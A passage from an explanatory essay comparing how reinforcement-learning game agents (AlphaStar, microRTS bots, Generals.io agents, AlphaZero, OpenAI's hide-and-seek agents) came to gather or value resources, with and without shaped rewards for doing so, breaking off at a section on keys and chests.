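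The explanation most relevant to this question would be a direct reward for building workers. In January 2019, DeepMind wrote that each agent in the league had its own learning objective, which could include "internal motivations that bias how the agent plays". For example, one agent might have to beat a range of competitors while building more of a particular unit. That objective rewards quantity, unlike the later reward for matching z. DeepMind's post doesn't name the units, but if one was ever the worker, the agent could have been trained to produce the surplus.

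DeepMind chose the agents that played MaNa from the mixture of strategies that the rest of the league could exploit least, so an agent whose extra workers regularly lost it games was unlikely to be chosen. The selection shows that agents could win with the surplus, but not that the surplus helped, since excellent control could have made up for a somewhat wasteful economy. Training also included policy distillation, which keeps an agent close to another policy. If that policy was the imitation agent, as it was later in 2019, the surplus grew despite a penalty for departing from human play.

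A controlled test would need worker counts from the imitation agent and later agents with and without the extra objectives. The 2019 article charts how many of each Protoss unit the agents built over 44 days of league training, but Vinyals and colleagues left out workers to make the chart easier to read.

Professional players could provide evidence, since DeepMind does not reward them for building anything. If they started building surplus workers and won more often, insurance would look like the better explanation. Irpan, writing soon after the broadcast, thought it was too early to tell whether people should copy AlphaStar's strategies. If professionals did not copy the surplus workers, the reason would still be unclear, because the strategy might work only for a player with AlphaStar's control. Comparing worker counts in professional games from before and after January 2019 would be a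 reasonable start, allowing for changes to the game's rules over that period.

### Later agents and human data

DeepMind's AlphaGo started learning Go by copying human games, and a year later AlphaGo Zero surpassed it without using any. Liu argued in 2021 that StarCraft still had no equivalent of AlphaGo Zero. AlphaStar used human data in three ways (the imitation start, the drift penalty and z), and Liu saw a huge gap between an agent that uses any human replays and one that uses no human knowledge.

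Han and colleagues relied more on human knowledge than DeepMind did, because they had far less computing power. Their agent, TStarBot-X, learned from 309,571 human replays of Zerg games and used AlphaStar's combination of rewards. When the scaled-down league got stuck on early attacks, they trained some opponents on replays of particular human strategies. They also wrote rules for a few critical situations, such as which building a player needs to produce a certain unit, and trained the main agent to follow them. The final agent won 35 of 36 games against four expert players. Some of its training opponents were rewarded only for winning, but they also started out imitating human play, so we can't tell from them whether that reward is enough to teach an agent to gather resources from scratch.

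Liu trained agents on a small economic task, in which a Protoss player has to build the largest economy it can at the start of a game. One agent used the human interface of the 2017 experiments, where building a worker means moving the camera, selecting the base on the screen and giving the order. The other used the raw interface, as AlphaStar did, and picked units from a list. In this task, the human interface allows about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ different actions and the raw one about 17 million. The agent with the raw interface learned faster, while the other's learning curve stayed flat.

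This experiment helps to explain the poor results of 2017, when most agents rewarded for their economy never learned to add workers. The easier raw interface may also explain some of AlphaStar's success that seems to come from human data. But the interface was not enough by itself, at least over a short run, because the agent that scored 149 without human data came from the same project.

*TacticCraft*, from July 2025, still builds on human games, using data from about 50,000 replays of Zerg players. It mentions that researchers have used build orders as a reward signal, as DeepMind did. Replays are plentiful and save a great deal of training, so researchers have good reason to use them even if an agent could learn without them. Their continued use is therefore not evidence that a StarCraft agent needs people to teach it to mine.

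## MicroRTS and Generals.io: the same game with the payment withdrawn or cancelled

Few teams can afford to repeat a StarCraft II or Dota 2 training run to measure the effect of one reward. MicroRTS and Generals.io are much smaller strategy games, and researchers have trained agents in both with and without rewards for resources.

MicroRTS is a two-player game built for research and played on a grid, usually between 8 and 64 squares wide. Workers harvest resources and carry them back to a base. The player spends the resources on more workers, barracks, and the combat units that barracks produce. Workers can also fight. A player wins by destroying all the opponent's units.

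### A combat unit worth more than a win

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *Action Guidance*, trained agents to beat a weak opponent that chose its moves at random, with a bias towards attacking and gathering. One set of agents received this shaped reward:

| Event | Reward | Number needed to match a win |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | 1 |
| Producing a combat unit | 7 | 1 |
| Harvesting one resource | 1 | 5 |
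| Returning one resource to base | 1 | 5 |
| Producing a worker | 1 | 5 |
| Making a valid attack | 1 | 5 |
| Constructing a building | 0.2 | 25 |
| Getting one square closer to the enemy base | 0.2 | 25 |

The agent earns more for a single combat unit than for winning, and it receives no penalty for losing. Three resources also earn it more than a win, because it gets 1 when a worker picks up each resource and another 1 when that resource reaches the base.

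Like OpenAI Five's rewards for gold, the rewards for gathering don't cancel out, and they give the agent a reason to delay winning. Only the reward for approaching the enemy base cancels out, because the agent loses it by moving away.

### Taking advice from a paid agent

Huang and Ontañón wanted to keep the fast learning that shaped rewards bring but avoid the distortion. Their method, action guidance, trains two agents on the same games. The auxiliary agent gets the shaped reward, while the main agent gets only the task's own reward, which in the full game is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

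At first, the auxiliary agent chooses 95% of the moves. Both agents learn from the results, each using its own reward, with a correction for moves that the other one chose. Later the auxiliary agent's share falls steadily, in most versions to zero, so that the main agent plays alone. The main agent never receives rewards for resources, but early on it learns from games played mostly by an agent that does.

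Huang and Ontañón tried three schedules. The short one kept guidance heavy for 800,000 steps, then faded it out over the next million. The long one kept it heavy for 2 million steps, then faded it out over the next 7 million. In the mixed one, the auxiliary agent's share fell only to 50%. They also tried skipping updates when a batch of play contained no reward, because they suspected that too many empty batches made the main agent settle on a useless policy.

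They tested these agents on three tasks. The first was to cross the map and attack, with a task reward of 1 per valid attack. The second was to produce combat units, with a task reward of 1 per unit. The third was the full game against the random opponent. The shaped rewards for the first two tasks were simpler than the one above. The attack task added a reward for getting closer to the enemy base, and the production task added rewards for harvesting, returning resources and building.

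The table gives the average task reward per game, with the spread across ten runs.

| Training | Attack | Produce combat units | Full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 3.30 ± 5.04 | 0.00 ± 0.01 | −0.07 ± 0.03 |
| Task reward only, skipping empty batches | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.01 | −0.05 ± 0.03 |
| Shaped reward | 10.00 ± 0.00 | 9.57 ± 0.30 | 0.08 ± 0.17 |
| Long guidance | 11.00 ± 0.00 | 8.31 ± 2.62 | 0.11 ± 0.35 |
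| Long guidance, skipping empty batches | 11.00 ± 0.01 | 6.96 ± 4.04 | 0.52 ± 0.35 |
| Mixed guidance | 11.00 ± 0.00 | 9.67 ± 0.17 | 0.40 ± 0.37 |
| Mixed guidance, skipping empty batches | 10.67 ± 0.12 | 9.36 ± 0.35 | 0.30 ± 0.42 |
| Short guidance | 11.00 ± 0.01 | 2.95 ± 4.48 | −0.06 ± 0.04 |
| Short guidance, skipping empty batches | 11.00 ± 0.00 | 9.48 ± 0.51 | −0.05 ± 0.03 |

In the full game, the agents rewarded only for the result learned nothing useful. They averaged −0.07, which probably means they drew most games. Like the win-only StarCraft agents of 2017, they had too few wins to learn from, so their failure is weak evidence about whether resources are worth gathering.

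The agents with the shaped reward averaged only 0.08, although they had learned a good deal about the game. In an example of their typical play, one had built workers, barracks and combat units and was attacking the enemy, but hadn't won by game step 6,000. An agent trained with guidance was about to win at step 440.

Some of the agents with the shaped reward learned to attack early with workers, a strategy called a worker rush, while others concentrated on harvesting and producing units. Huang and Ontañón think this variety arose because very different styles earned similar amounts of shaped reward. The agents with long guidance that skipped empty batches almost always learned the worker rush.

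The rewards for resources and units probably explain much of the heavy economic play in this experiment. A random opponent is easy to beat with a few workers, and a large economy only delays the win. The discount factor of 0.99 would give an agent a reason to win quickly, which the match result alone wouldn't.

### What the guided agent inherited

The production task shows more about gathering, because an agent needs resources to keep producing combat units. Agents trained with the shaped reward harvested everything on the map before producing any combat units. The harvesting reward was easier to find, so they presumably learned to exploit it first.

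Agents with short guidance that skipped empty batches learned to harvest and produce at the same time. In the illustrated games, the guided agent had three combat units at step 890, while the agent with the shaped reward did not reach three until step 1,410. Both kinds of agent ended up with about the same number of units, 9.48 and 9.57 on average, so the final count does not reflect this difference in timing.

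The main agent learned from an agent that was rewarded for harvesting, so it may have kept harvesting because its early experience was full of it. The agents without such an adviser produced no combat units. Because of this confound, the experiment can't show that the usefulness of resources is enough to teach gathering from scratch.

The main agent did more than copy its adviser's routine of harvesting first and producing later. Its results dipped between about 1 and 2 million steps, as it broke away from that routine, and then recovered with a better one. It kept gathering resources but changed the timing to suit production. This is what one would expect if it had learned what resources were for, much as Zambaldi and colleagues' StarCraft agents collected minerals when they were rewarded only for marines.

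Longer guidance had the opposite effect. On the same task, agents with long guidance that skipped empty batches were never rewarded for harvesting, yet they harvested everything before producing anything, as the agents with the shaped reward did. Huang and Ontañón suggest that longer guidance makes the task reward easier to find but biases how the agent pursues it. A resource reward can therefore shape the habits of an agent that never receives it.

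In the full game, the confound makes the result more convincing. The guided agents had learned from an agent rewarded for harvesting and building, which should have pushed them towards a larger economy, but they still settled on early attacks. However, Huang and Ontañón describe these styles from watching games and don't report how many resources each agent harvested. A worker rush also needs some income, since the player has to keep producing workers.

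### A schedule that withdraws the payments

Later microRTS researchers made winning worth more but kept the rewards for resources. *Transformers as Policies for Variable Action Environments* (2023) gives a reward of 10 for a win, −10 for a loss, 1 for each resource harvested, 1 for each attack and 0.2 for each building. The paper kept its reward close to the one in *Gym-μRTS* (2021), which introduced an agent that won 91% of its games against a pool of bots on one map.

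That agent did worst against Droplet, a bot that usually destroyed the agent's first barracks. The agent kept trying to build another until it ran out of resources, then lost to Droplet, which still had some. The reward for a building could have encouraged these attempts, but *Gym-μRTS* points to the agent's inexperience, because other bots rarely destroyed the barracks so early.

Goodfriend (2024) withdrew the rewards for gathering partway through training RAISocketAI, the agent described in *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS*. In 2023 it became the first deep reinforcement learning agent to win the annual microRTS competition. It learned from three rewards: a shaped reward adapted from *Gym-μRTS*, the result of the game, and the difference between the two players' units, valued by cost. Goodfriend changed the weights of these rewards over the first 300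 million steps.

| Steps (millions) | Shaped reward | Game result | Difference in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–90 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 90–150 | falls to 0 | rises to 0.50 | rises to 0.50 |
| 150–180 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 180–240 | 0 | rises to 0.99 | falls to 0.01 |
| 240–300 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The shaped reward was gone by the halfway point. A small weight on the difference in units remained, and its influence may have been larger than 1%, since the combined cost of many units can far exceed the 1 given for a win. Three more rounds of training followed, each 100 million steps long. The first temporarily raised the weight on units back to 0.5, but none of them restored the shaped reward.

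After the first 300 million steps, the agent won 91% of its games against the *Gym-μRTS* pool of bots but only 20% against CoacAI, the 2020 champion. By the end of the extra rounds, in which it practised against CoacAI and the 2021 champion Mayari, it won 98% overall and about 90% against each champion. By then it had trained for roughly 450 million steps without a reward for harvesting, and an agent that had stopped gathering could hardly have improved so much. It may have kept gathering because gathering helped it win. But it had also learned to gather while it was rewarded for it, and Goodfriend doesn't report harvesting rates before and after that reward ended.

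Goodfriend brought the shaped reward back during extra training to adapt the agent to three unusual maps. The reward's weight rose to 0.4 in the middle of this training and fell to zero again before the end. On a large map with distant resources, the win rate rose from below 10% to above 90%. Goodfriend doesn't report trying the same training without the shaped reward, so the improvement could come from practice on the map alone.

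Gradual withdrawal has also been used outside microRTS. Goodfriend notes that the winning agent in the first season of Lux AI, a similar strategy contest on Kaggle, trained with shaped rewards on a small map and then with a win-only reward on larger ones.

Goodfriend says that rushing the enemy with combat units and spare workers works well on every map except the largest, which is 64 squares wide. Building up forces before attacking seems to work better there, but the agent never learned to do it. It beat the simple worker-rush bot in 98% of games on that map and lost every game to the other three opponents. The network for that map had trained for its first 100 million steps with a weight of 0.8 on the shaped reward. So rewarding an agent for gathering and building doesn't ensure that it learns to invest when doing so would help it win. Games on this map are also nearly four times as long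 as on the next largest, which makes it harder for the agent to connect early decisions with the result.

In a follow-up, Goodfriend first trained an agent to imitate Mayari, a scripted bot, then trained it further with the game result as its only reward. It won 88% of its games in the same benchmark, the same share as RAISocketAI. Like AlphaStar, it could have learned to run its economy from the player it copied.

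On the largest map, the agent trained only by imitation had a 40% win rate against Mayari and 20% against CoacAI. After further training on wins and losses, those rates fell to 5% and 0%. An agent trained only on the result can evidently lose a useful strategy as well as find one. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (October 2026), a paper on microRTS, still describes shaped rewards as often necessary to get learning started.

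### Generals.io: payments for land, army and castles

Generals.io is a browser game played by thousands of people. Each player starts with one square of a grid, occupied by a general, and wins by capturing the enemy's general. The main resource is the army. A general produces one unit every two turns. Players claim empty squares by moving onto them, and every fifty turns each square they own gains one unit, so a player who expands faster soon has a larger army.

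Capturing neutral castles is a slower way to build an army. Taking one uses up 40 to 50 units, and the castle then produces one unit every two turns, so it takes 80 to 100 turns to replace them. Until then, the player has fewer units for attack or defence. Players see only the area around their own squares, but a public scoreboard shows how much land and army each side has.

Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, trained an agent in two stages. It first learned to imitate people from 16,320 games involving strong players, and then improved through self-play, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. To speed up the second stage, they added potential-based shaping with this score:

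Φ = 0.3 φ_land + 0.3 φ_army + 0.4 φ_castle

Each part compares the agent's holdings with the enemy's. For land,

φ_land = log(agent's land / enemy's land) / log(maximum ratio)

where the maximum ratio is a constant that keeps the result between −1 and 1. The logarithm makes a lead and an equal deficit the same size with opposite signs. Suppose the maximum ratio is 2 and the agent has 60 squares to the enemy's 40. Then φ_land is log 1.5 / log 2, or about 0.58, and contributes about 0.18 to Φ.

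An agent that builds that lead from an even start receives 0.18 in reward and loses it when the game ends, so the best policy is the same as under the win-only reward.

The agents still learned to play differently. Without shaping, self-play soon produced a very aggressive agent that spent most of its time gathering its army and attacking, and experienced players could fend off its attacks. With shaping, the agent concentrated on building a material advantage and took fewer unnecessary risks. It won 71.9% of 2,000 games against the unshaped version.

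Straka (2026), in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, adds that the shaped agents expanded much more effectively and sometimes invested in a castle, which the unshaped agent never did. The unshaped agent still gathered an army, which it could use at once, but it neglected resources that take longer to become useful. It had started by imitating strong human players, who presumably do take castles, so training on wins alone may even have removed a habit it began with.

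Straka also varied the weights on land, army and castles. One agent expanded more, another hoarded army and a third went after castles. Although these rewards cancel out, they determined how each agent learned to play in the available training time. Khabibullaev and Dandekar found a similar gap between theory and practice on their small grids, but Straka's agents could compete with skilled people.

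The final version also trained against a pool of earlier agents. It reached the top 25 on the one-on-one leaderboard and won 54.8% of 529 games against Human.exe, previously the strongest bot. According to Straka, imitation alone had reached about the top 150, and self-play without shaping had reached about the top 100.

Straka thinks aggression worked well enough to keep being reinforced, and the agent hadn't played enough to discover something better. Another possible explanation is that the win-only reward gives too little reason to invest in land and castles. If Straka is right, a win-only agent should learn to play well with much more training, even without a reward for land.

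### The payments removed, and training from scratch

Straka, Lisý and Schmid tested that possibility in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their new agent started with random play and saw no human games, and its only rewards were 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A simulator running on graphics chips made it practical to train on about 260 billion steps of experience, by Straka's count, compared with about 143 million for the earlier agent.

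Generals.io posed the same problem that the win-only agents had failed to overcome in microRTS. On a full-size map, an agent that moves at random almost never captures the enemy general. The researchers therefore started the two generals only 2 to 6 squares apart and moved them further apart in stages, each time the agent could win at least 60% of its games against an opponent moving at random. The agent won often enough early on to learn without rewards for land or castles.

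After a week of training on four GPUs, the agent was better than any human player. It finished first in all ten weekly standings over a two-month trial and beat the two highest-rated people 189–67 and 32–18. It also won 22 of 23 games against the 2025 agent that had been rewarded for land, army and castles. Its one loss was due to a connection failure.

This is much stronger evidence than the guided microRTS agents provide. The new agent had no adviser rewarded for resources, no human examples and no period of shaped reward that could have left a habit. It could hardly have beaten the best players without taking a lot of land, because land produces army, and it apparently learned to take land just because doing so helps it win.

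The designers still helped the agent in other ways. Its inputs included running totals of both sides' land and army and the positions of castles it had seen. This information makes it easier to notice that the side with more land tends to win, though it doesn't reward the agent for taking land. The designers also set the discount factor to 1, which Straka considers important because an agent that discounts future rewards will rush to finish when it is ahead and take risks to do so. The microRTS agents that learned the worker rush did discount future rewards, which gave them less reason to invest.

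Straka and colleagues also compared the two rewards directly, on smaller maps. They trained four agents with each reward and kept everything else the same, including the gradual increase in distance between the generals. The shaped reward used a simpler potential with no term for castles, in which a 30% lead in land or a 60% lead in army earned the maximum of 0.3.

The shaped agents were slightly behind for the first 1,500 rounds of training. By 5,000 rounds, after about a day, they led by about 150 Elo points and won 75% of games against the unshaped agents. By 10,000 rounds, the average lead had fallen to 93 points. Two of the four pairs were level, and the shaped agent still led by 152 and 219 points in the other two.

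Straka and colleagues expect the gap to narrow further with more training, since their final agent had roughly ten times as much experience as these agents. That seems likely given the trend and how well the final agent plays, but they didn't train a shaped agent for as long, so the shaped reward might still help at that scale.

The comparison measures playing strength and gives no figures for land or castles. An unshaped agent could play as well as a shaped one while holding less land, or hold just as much and fight worse. Straka and colleagues released the replays of all 1,147 rated games from the two-month trial, so it would be fairly easy to compare how much land the win-only agent and its human opponents held at each stage and how often they took castles. Measuring the effect of the resource rewards would require the same counts from the paired training runs, where only the reward differed.

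## Chess and hide-and-seek: agents never paid for pieces or objects

The Generals.io agent rewarded only for winning must have learned that land is useful, but nobody has measured how highly it valued land. Researchers have made that kind of measurement for chess, where the resources are the pieces, which players call material. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess without any reward for capturing or keeping pieces.

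Each player starts with eight pawns, two knights, two bishops, two rooks, a queen and a king. A player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that it cannot escape. Beginners learn that a pawn is worth roughly 1 point, a knight or a bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Players worked out these values from experience. They aren't in the rules and don't count towards the result.

Captured pieces leave the board, so a chess player can't stockpile them the way a StarCraft player does with minerals. Acquisitive behaviour in chess means keeping your own pieces and taking your opponent's.

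### How a prediction of the result comes to track material

Older chess programs had built-in values for pieces. Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, judged a position by adding up features that people had designed and weighted, including material (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). DeepMind gave AlphaZero only the rules. It started with random play, used no human games, and learned from results scored as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

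AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network produces a probability p for each move and a number v between −1 and 1, which estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. The search uses both to explore possible continuations and then chooses a move. After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result, π records how much the search explored each move, and θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second pulls p towards the moves that the search explored most, and the third keeps θ small, so none of the three includes a count of pieces.

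The network learns the value of material through the first term. Suppose that in AlphaZero's practice games, players who are a rook ahead win 80% of the time, draw 15% and lose 5%. Their average result is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. A network that ignores the rook and predicts 0 in all these positions has an average squared error of 0.85. Predicting 0.75 reduces the error to about 0.29, the lowest possible for any single prediction. Training therefore raises v when a player is a rook ahead, which requires the network to detect the extra rook.

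The prediction then changes how AlphaZero plays. A move that wins a rook leads to positions with a higher v, so the search explores it more and chooses it more often. The second term then raises that move's probability in p, and the network begins to favor such captures before any search. AlphaZero also gets better at turning an extra rook into a win, so having one predicts the result even more reliably.

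The value of chess pieces was probably easier to learn than the value of minerals in StarCraft, where AlphaStar depended on human games. This is partly because the search uses the exact rules, so it can find a nearby checkmate even before the network has learned anything. The network's input also shows each type of piece on its own eight-by-eight grid, so the network has to learn that a rook is worth having but not how to recognise one.

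Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that after about nine hours of training, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 games against Stockfish.

### Reading material out of the network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts inside the network. They mainly used linear probes, small separate models that each estimate one quantity from a network's internal numbers. Each of AlphaZero's 20 layers turns a position into 16,384 numbers. A probe multiplies each of a layer's numbers by a weight and adds up the results to estimate, for example, how far ahead one side is in material.

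The researchers trained each probe on about 100,000 positions from human games, leaving AlphaZero unchanged, and tested it on 30,000 others. A probe scores 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average. The researchers repeated this for every layer and for versions of the network saved at different points during a million training steps. If a probe does well on a trained network and badly on an untrained one, training has made that quantity easier to read from the network.

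A longer account, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), covers piece counts. A probe could recover each side's piece count from any layer at any point in training, and even from the raw input. It could recover the difference between the two counts only after training, and more easily from deeper layers.

This is slightly odd, because the difference is just one count minus the other. The reason is that McGrath and colleagues penalised probes for using many of the network's numbers, so a probe couldn't easily add up both sides' pieces square by square. A good score despite that penalty suggests that the network had already computed the difference and stored it in a few numbers.

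A network can hold information that it never uses, and the researchers stress that their probes find correlations rather than causes. Their second analysis is closer to behaviour because it concerns v, which guides the search. At each stage of training, they fitted a simple formula that predicted v from only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Dividing the rook's weight in this formula by the pawn's gives the rook's implicit value in pawns. After 128,000 steps, the piece values calculated this way were close to the conventional ones.

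McGrath and colleagues also tried predicting v from six broader measures taken from Stockfish. At the start of training, none helped. Material and space (control of territory) were the first to matter, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and piece mobility had no detectable influence until after 8,000 steps and became important only from about 32,000. They conclude that AlphaZero learned most of what it knew about material between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, before it settled on standard opening moves.

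AlphaZero's play changed over the same period. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, studied games between saved versions of AlphaZero before he saw the other results. He judged that the version from 16,000 steps had a crude understanding of material and lost games through bad exchanges, while the version from 32,000 steps understood material well. The later version won all 100 of their games, but it had presumably improved in other ways too, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of understanding material better.

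The estimates of piece values have a similar weakness, because they come from human games, where a player who is a rook ahead has often outplayed the opponent in other ways too. Some of the rook's estimated value may reflect those other advantages.

### What a piece is worth when the rules change

Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, estimated piece values from the results of games instead of the network's predictions. They had AlphaZero play 10,000 games against itself at one second a move, then fitted the formula

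g = tanh(w · d)

where d lists the differences in piece counts in a position, w holds a weight for each type of piece, and tanh squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1. They chose the weights that best predicted who went on to win, and divided them all by the weight for a pawn.

They also trained separate copies of AlphaZero from scratch on nine variants of chess. In Torpedo chess, a pawn can advance one or two squares on any move, not only its first. In Pawn-sideways chess, a pawn can step one square to the side in addition to its normal moves.

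| Piece | Textbook | Ordinary chess | Torpedo | Pawn-sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Knight | 3 | 3.05 | 2.25 | 1.80 |
| Bishop | 3 | 3.33 | 2.46 | 1.98 |
| Rook | 5 | 5.63 | 3.58 | 2.99 |
| Queen | 9 | 9.50 | 7.12 | 5.92 |

The values for ordinary chess are close to the textbook ones. Tomašev and colleagues caution against treating the AlphaZero values as a gold standard, since AlphaZero's games don't capture the full variety of human play and tend to be longer than human games.

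These figures estimate how much an extra piece helped AlphaZero win, whereas the 2022 figures estimate how much the network predicted it would help. Both sets are close to the textbook values, so the network seems to have learned roughly what the pieces are worth for winning.

The variants changed what pieces could do while the reward stayed the same. All values are relative to a pawn, so the lower figures for other pieces mostly mean that pawns had become more useful. In ordinary chess, giving up a knight for two pawns loses about one pawn's worth of material. In Pawn-sideways chess it is roughly an even trade, and the researchers saw AlphaZero make such trades frequently. That observation is informal, but it suggests AlphaZero had learned that pawns were stronger. The figures in the table don't show this, because they come from game results and would have shifted even if it had not.

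A designer who wanted to reward captures would have needed a new set of piece values for each variant. Rewards based on the textbook values would have discouraged AlphaZero from trading a knight for two pawns in a variant where the trade was fair.

### Giving material away

In another variant, Self-capture chess, players may take their own pieces. AlphaZero did so in 52.5% of games, usually to remove a pawn. According to Kramnik's analysis, a self-capture can open a line for an attack or give a threatened king a way out.

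About 1% of the self-captures removed AlphaZero's own queen, its most valuable piece. According to Tomašev and colleagues, most of these captures were unnecessary and came in positions it was already winning. AlphaZero had no incentive to win quickly, so if it could win without the queen, it gained nothing by keeping it. Even a tiny reward for keeping pieces would have given it a reason not to capture its own queen.

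AlphaZero also sacrificed pieces in ordinary chess, giving them up for a long-term positional advantage in several of its games against Stockfish. Silver and colleagues take this as a sign that it judged pieces by their context more than earlier programs did. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaZero* (2018), says that the program seemed to place less value on material than is usual in modern chess. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who studied its games, emphasised how it kept its own pieces active and restricted its opponent's.

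This is consistent with piece values that match the textbook, because those values are averages over many positions, while v depends on the whole board. Suppose that giving up a knight exposes the enemy king and raises AlphaZero's expected result from 0.1 to 0.3. AlphaZero should give up the knight, even though being a knight down is bad on average. Now suppose it also received a reward of 0.1 for every point of material it still had at the end. If it never won the material back, it would lose 0.3 in reward for the knight's three points and gain only 0.2 from the better position, so it should keep the knight.

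An agent that sacrifices pieces may still have a reward for material, because a large enough reward for winning would outweigh it. We know that AlphaZero had no reward for material. Its sacrifices are evidence of how readily it gives up pieces it has learned to value when something else matters more.

AlphaZero learned what pieces are worth before it learned when to sacrifice them. Kramnik noticed that the version from 32,000 training steps underestimated the long-term sacrifices made by the version from 64,000, which won 79 of their 100 games and lost one. By 128,000 steps, AlphaZero could sometimes accept such a sacrifice, survive the attack and win with the extra material.

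The probe results are consistent with this. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score, which also accounts for where the pieces stand, became harder to read from AlphaZero's later layers than from its earlier ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses such information in intermediate calculations and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

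Probes built from human concepts can only find concepts that people have already named. A later study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), found features in AlphaZero's games that are absent from human games, so some of its sacrifices may be based on ideas that chess players haven't described.

Although AlphaZero was never rewarded for pieces, v works rather like an internal reward for material. When the search compares two continuations, it tends to prefer the one that keeps more pieces, long before the game is decided. A designer could have produced a similar tendency from the start with potential-based shaping, using the textbook piece values as Φ. AlphaZero learned it from wins and losses, and further games could correct it. Without further training, v might overrate pieces in a game where they had stopped being useful, but these studies didn't test that.

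### Hide-and-seek: boxes, ramps and locks

Chess players start the game with their resources. In OpenAI's simulated game of hide-and-seek, boxes and ramps are scattered around an arena with walls and rooms, so the agents have to go and get them. The hiders try to stay out of the seekers' sight. Agents on both teams can grab objects, move them and lock them in place. The seekers can't move during a preparation phase at the start of each game.

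After that phase, the hiders receive a reward of 1 at each step when all of them are hidden and −1 when a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. Over 100 steps, the hiders collect 100 if they all stay hidden and 0 if a seeker can see any of them for half of that time. Agents also lose reward for going too far outside the play area, but they get no reward for touching an object.

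OpenAI trained the agents by self-play, with the same system it had used for OpenAI Five. Six strategies appeared in turn. The table shows roughly how many games the agents had played in total when each appeared.

| Strategy | Team | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From the start |
| Building shelters by moving boxes and locking them | Hiders | 25 million |
| Using ramps to climb into shelters | Seekers | 100 million |
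| Moving ramps out of reach and locking them | Hiders | 110 million |
| Climbing onto a box and riding it to the shelter | Seekers | 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes before building a shelter | Hiders | 458 million |

The ramps are the clearest case of an object becoming valuable because of how it affects winning. The hiders had no use for ramps themselves, and for the first 100 million games the seekers hadn't learned to use them either. About 10 million games after the seekers learned to climb into shelters, the hiders began to take control of the ramps in response, even though the reward and the rules hadn't changed.

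The fifth strategy exploited a quirk in the simulation. Agents move by applying a force to themselves, even when standing on a box, and if they hold on to the box, it moves with them. The seekers climbed a locked ramp onto a box and rode the box to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box.

The hiders locked even boxes that they didn't need for the shelter. Each new kind of locking came after the seekers had found a way to use the objects that the hiders then locked, which suggests that the hiders were responding to those specific threats. Someone who saw only the final agents might think they had a general urge to control objects.

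OpenAI's designers never rewarded building, but their rules made locking objects worthwhile. Only the team that locks an object can unlock it, so the seekers can't pull a locked shelter apart or recover a locked ramp. The preparation phase also helps the hiders by giving them time to move boxes before anyone can chase them.

The agents needed enough training to learn even useful behavior. OpenAI varied the batch size, the amount of experience that the agents learned from in each update. With the two smallest batch sizes it reported, the hiders never learned to defend against ramps within the number of games allowed, although ramps were just as dangerous to them as to hiders trained with larger batches.

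### Rewarding the handling of objects directly

For comparison, OpenAI trained other agents in the same arena with a curiosity reward, which they got for reaching situations they had rarely seen before. In the simplest version, only the positions of the boxes counted, so the agents got a reward for pushing boxes to new places, which is close to rewarding them for handling objects. They moved the boxes in what OpenAI describes as a seemingly undirected way, while the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. When the reward took more of the surroundings into account, the curious agents interacted with objects even less meaningfully.

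The comparison relies on OpenAI's impression of the agents' behaviour, but it distinguishes moving boxes to new places from moving them to useful ones, which a count of moved boxes would not. The curious agents were rewarded for pushing boxes anywhere new, while the hiders had reason to move a box only to where it would block a view or a path.

The hiders' skill with boxes was also tied to the game. OpenAI gave the trained agents new tasks to test whether their skills would carry over. In many of the tasks, they did better than agents trained from scratch or on curiosity, but they didn't learn dramatically faster. They could place boxes precisely to build a shelter, but couldn't use that skill elsewhere without much more training. This counts against the idea that they had developed a broad interest in controlling objects, though it may only mean that their skills were hard to adapt.

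Like the last Generals.io agent, AlphaZero and the hiders had no human examples to copy and no earlier reward for resources. The reward for winning or staying hidden was enough to make pieces and boxes worth having, to the extent that they helped under the rules. The agents gave up or left alone resources that didn't help, such as a queen in a game already won or a ramp that nobody could use.

Both games are also zero-sum, so whatever hurts one side helps the other. Capturing a rook is useful because the opponent no longer has it, and the hiders locked ramps only to keep the seekers from using them. Much of what agents do to take or control resources in these two games therefore works by denying them to an opponent. An agent with no opponent would have no reason to learn to deny resources to others, however useful those resources were for its own goal.

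## Keys and chests: collecting that continues after it stops being useful

In the Keys and Chests experiment, agents learned to collect keys to open chests, and kept collecting them when there were too few chests to use them on. An agent that has only encountered useful resources has no chance to learn when to stop collecting them. AlphaZero, by contrast, learned from its practice games both that pieces help it win and when to give them up.

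### Scarce keys in training, plentiful keys in the test

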